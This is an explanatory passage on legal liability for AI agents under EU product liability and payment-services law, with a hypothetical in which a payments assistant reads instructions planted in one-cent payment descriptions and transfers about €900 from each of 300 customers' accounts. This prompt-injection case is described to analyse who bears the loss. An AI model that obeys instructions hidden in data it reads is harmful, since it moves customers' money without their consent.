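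For the shop's refund tool, the contract matters more than product liability law. If another shop pays refunds it doesn't owe, the directive gives it no claim, because the loss is purely financial and falls on a business. The managers therefore offer the two other shops an arrangement in which each side pays for what it controls. Each shop bears wrongful refunds up to the daily limit it has chosen. The shop that built the tool pays anything above that limit, and any refund the tool makes after someone has switched it off. If a shop sets a limit of €200 and a bug lets the tool pay out €1,500 in a day, the builder owes €1,300. This gives the builder a reason to test the limit.

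### A warning the deployer ignored

Suppose a payments company in the EU licenses an assistant that can read customers' transactions and, if the company turns on a setting, transfer their money. A warning beside the setting says that anyone who sends a customer money could use the payment's description to make the assistant transfer money out. It tells deployers not to turn on transfers unless the customer confirms each one outside the chat. The company turns them on without that confirmation to make the assistant more convenient.

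A stranger then sends one cent to each of 300 customers, with instructions in the payment description. When the customers ask the assistant for an overview of their spending, it reads the instructions and transfers an average of €900 from each account. The total loss is €270,000, and nobody can find the stranger. The company's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at €60,000 and makes the company cover any claim that results from ignoring the documentation.

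The customers would first claim against the payments company, because payment law gives them a stronger claim than product liability law. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a company normally has until the end of the next business day to refund a payment the customer didn't authorise. The company would argue that customers authorised the transfers when they accepted the assistant's terms. The customers would answer that they had asked for an overview and never agreed to these payments. The law is unsettled on how far general consent to an AI assistant covers individual payments, but the customers have the better argument here. The company also skipped the strong authentication that the directive normally requires, such as a code or fingerprint for each payment. When a company skips required authentication, customers bear the loss only if they acted fraudulently.

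In the United States, federal law also limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers that they report promptly. If California law applied, AB 316 would prevent the company from arguing that the assistant had acted on its own.

If the payments company were insolvent, the customers might sue the developer. They would argue that the software should have refused to make transfers without a separate confirmation, and that a warning to the company did nothing to protect them. The developer would point to the warning and the company's decision to ignore it. A simpler defence would be that the new directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the stolen money. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for financial loss without injury or damage to other property. The customers could try an ordinary negligence claim under national or state law, but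 courts differ on when a company owes strangers a duty to protect them from such losses.

The result could change if the planted text had made the assistant delete customers' private files, because the directive would then cover the damage. Neither the warning nor the stranger's crime would be enough to free the developer from liability, and the developer's contract with the payments company would not limit the customers' claims.

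After refunding its customers, the payments company would try to recover the money from the developer. It would argue that the agent was badly designed and that the developer knew customers wanted transfers without interruptions. If the developer had published an example configuration with confirmations turned off, the company would cite that too. The developer would answer that it had described this exact attack next to the setting and that the contract required the company to follow the documentation.

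The developer would probably win unless the company could prove something like deliberate misconduct, or gross negligence in places where that overrides a liability cap. Even if the company won its ordinary claim, it would still bear at least €210,000 of the loss because of the cap. If the developer won and a court enforced the promise to cover claims, the company would bear the full €270,000 and might also have to pay the developer's costs of defending itself against the customers.
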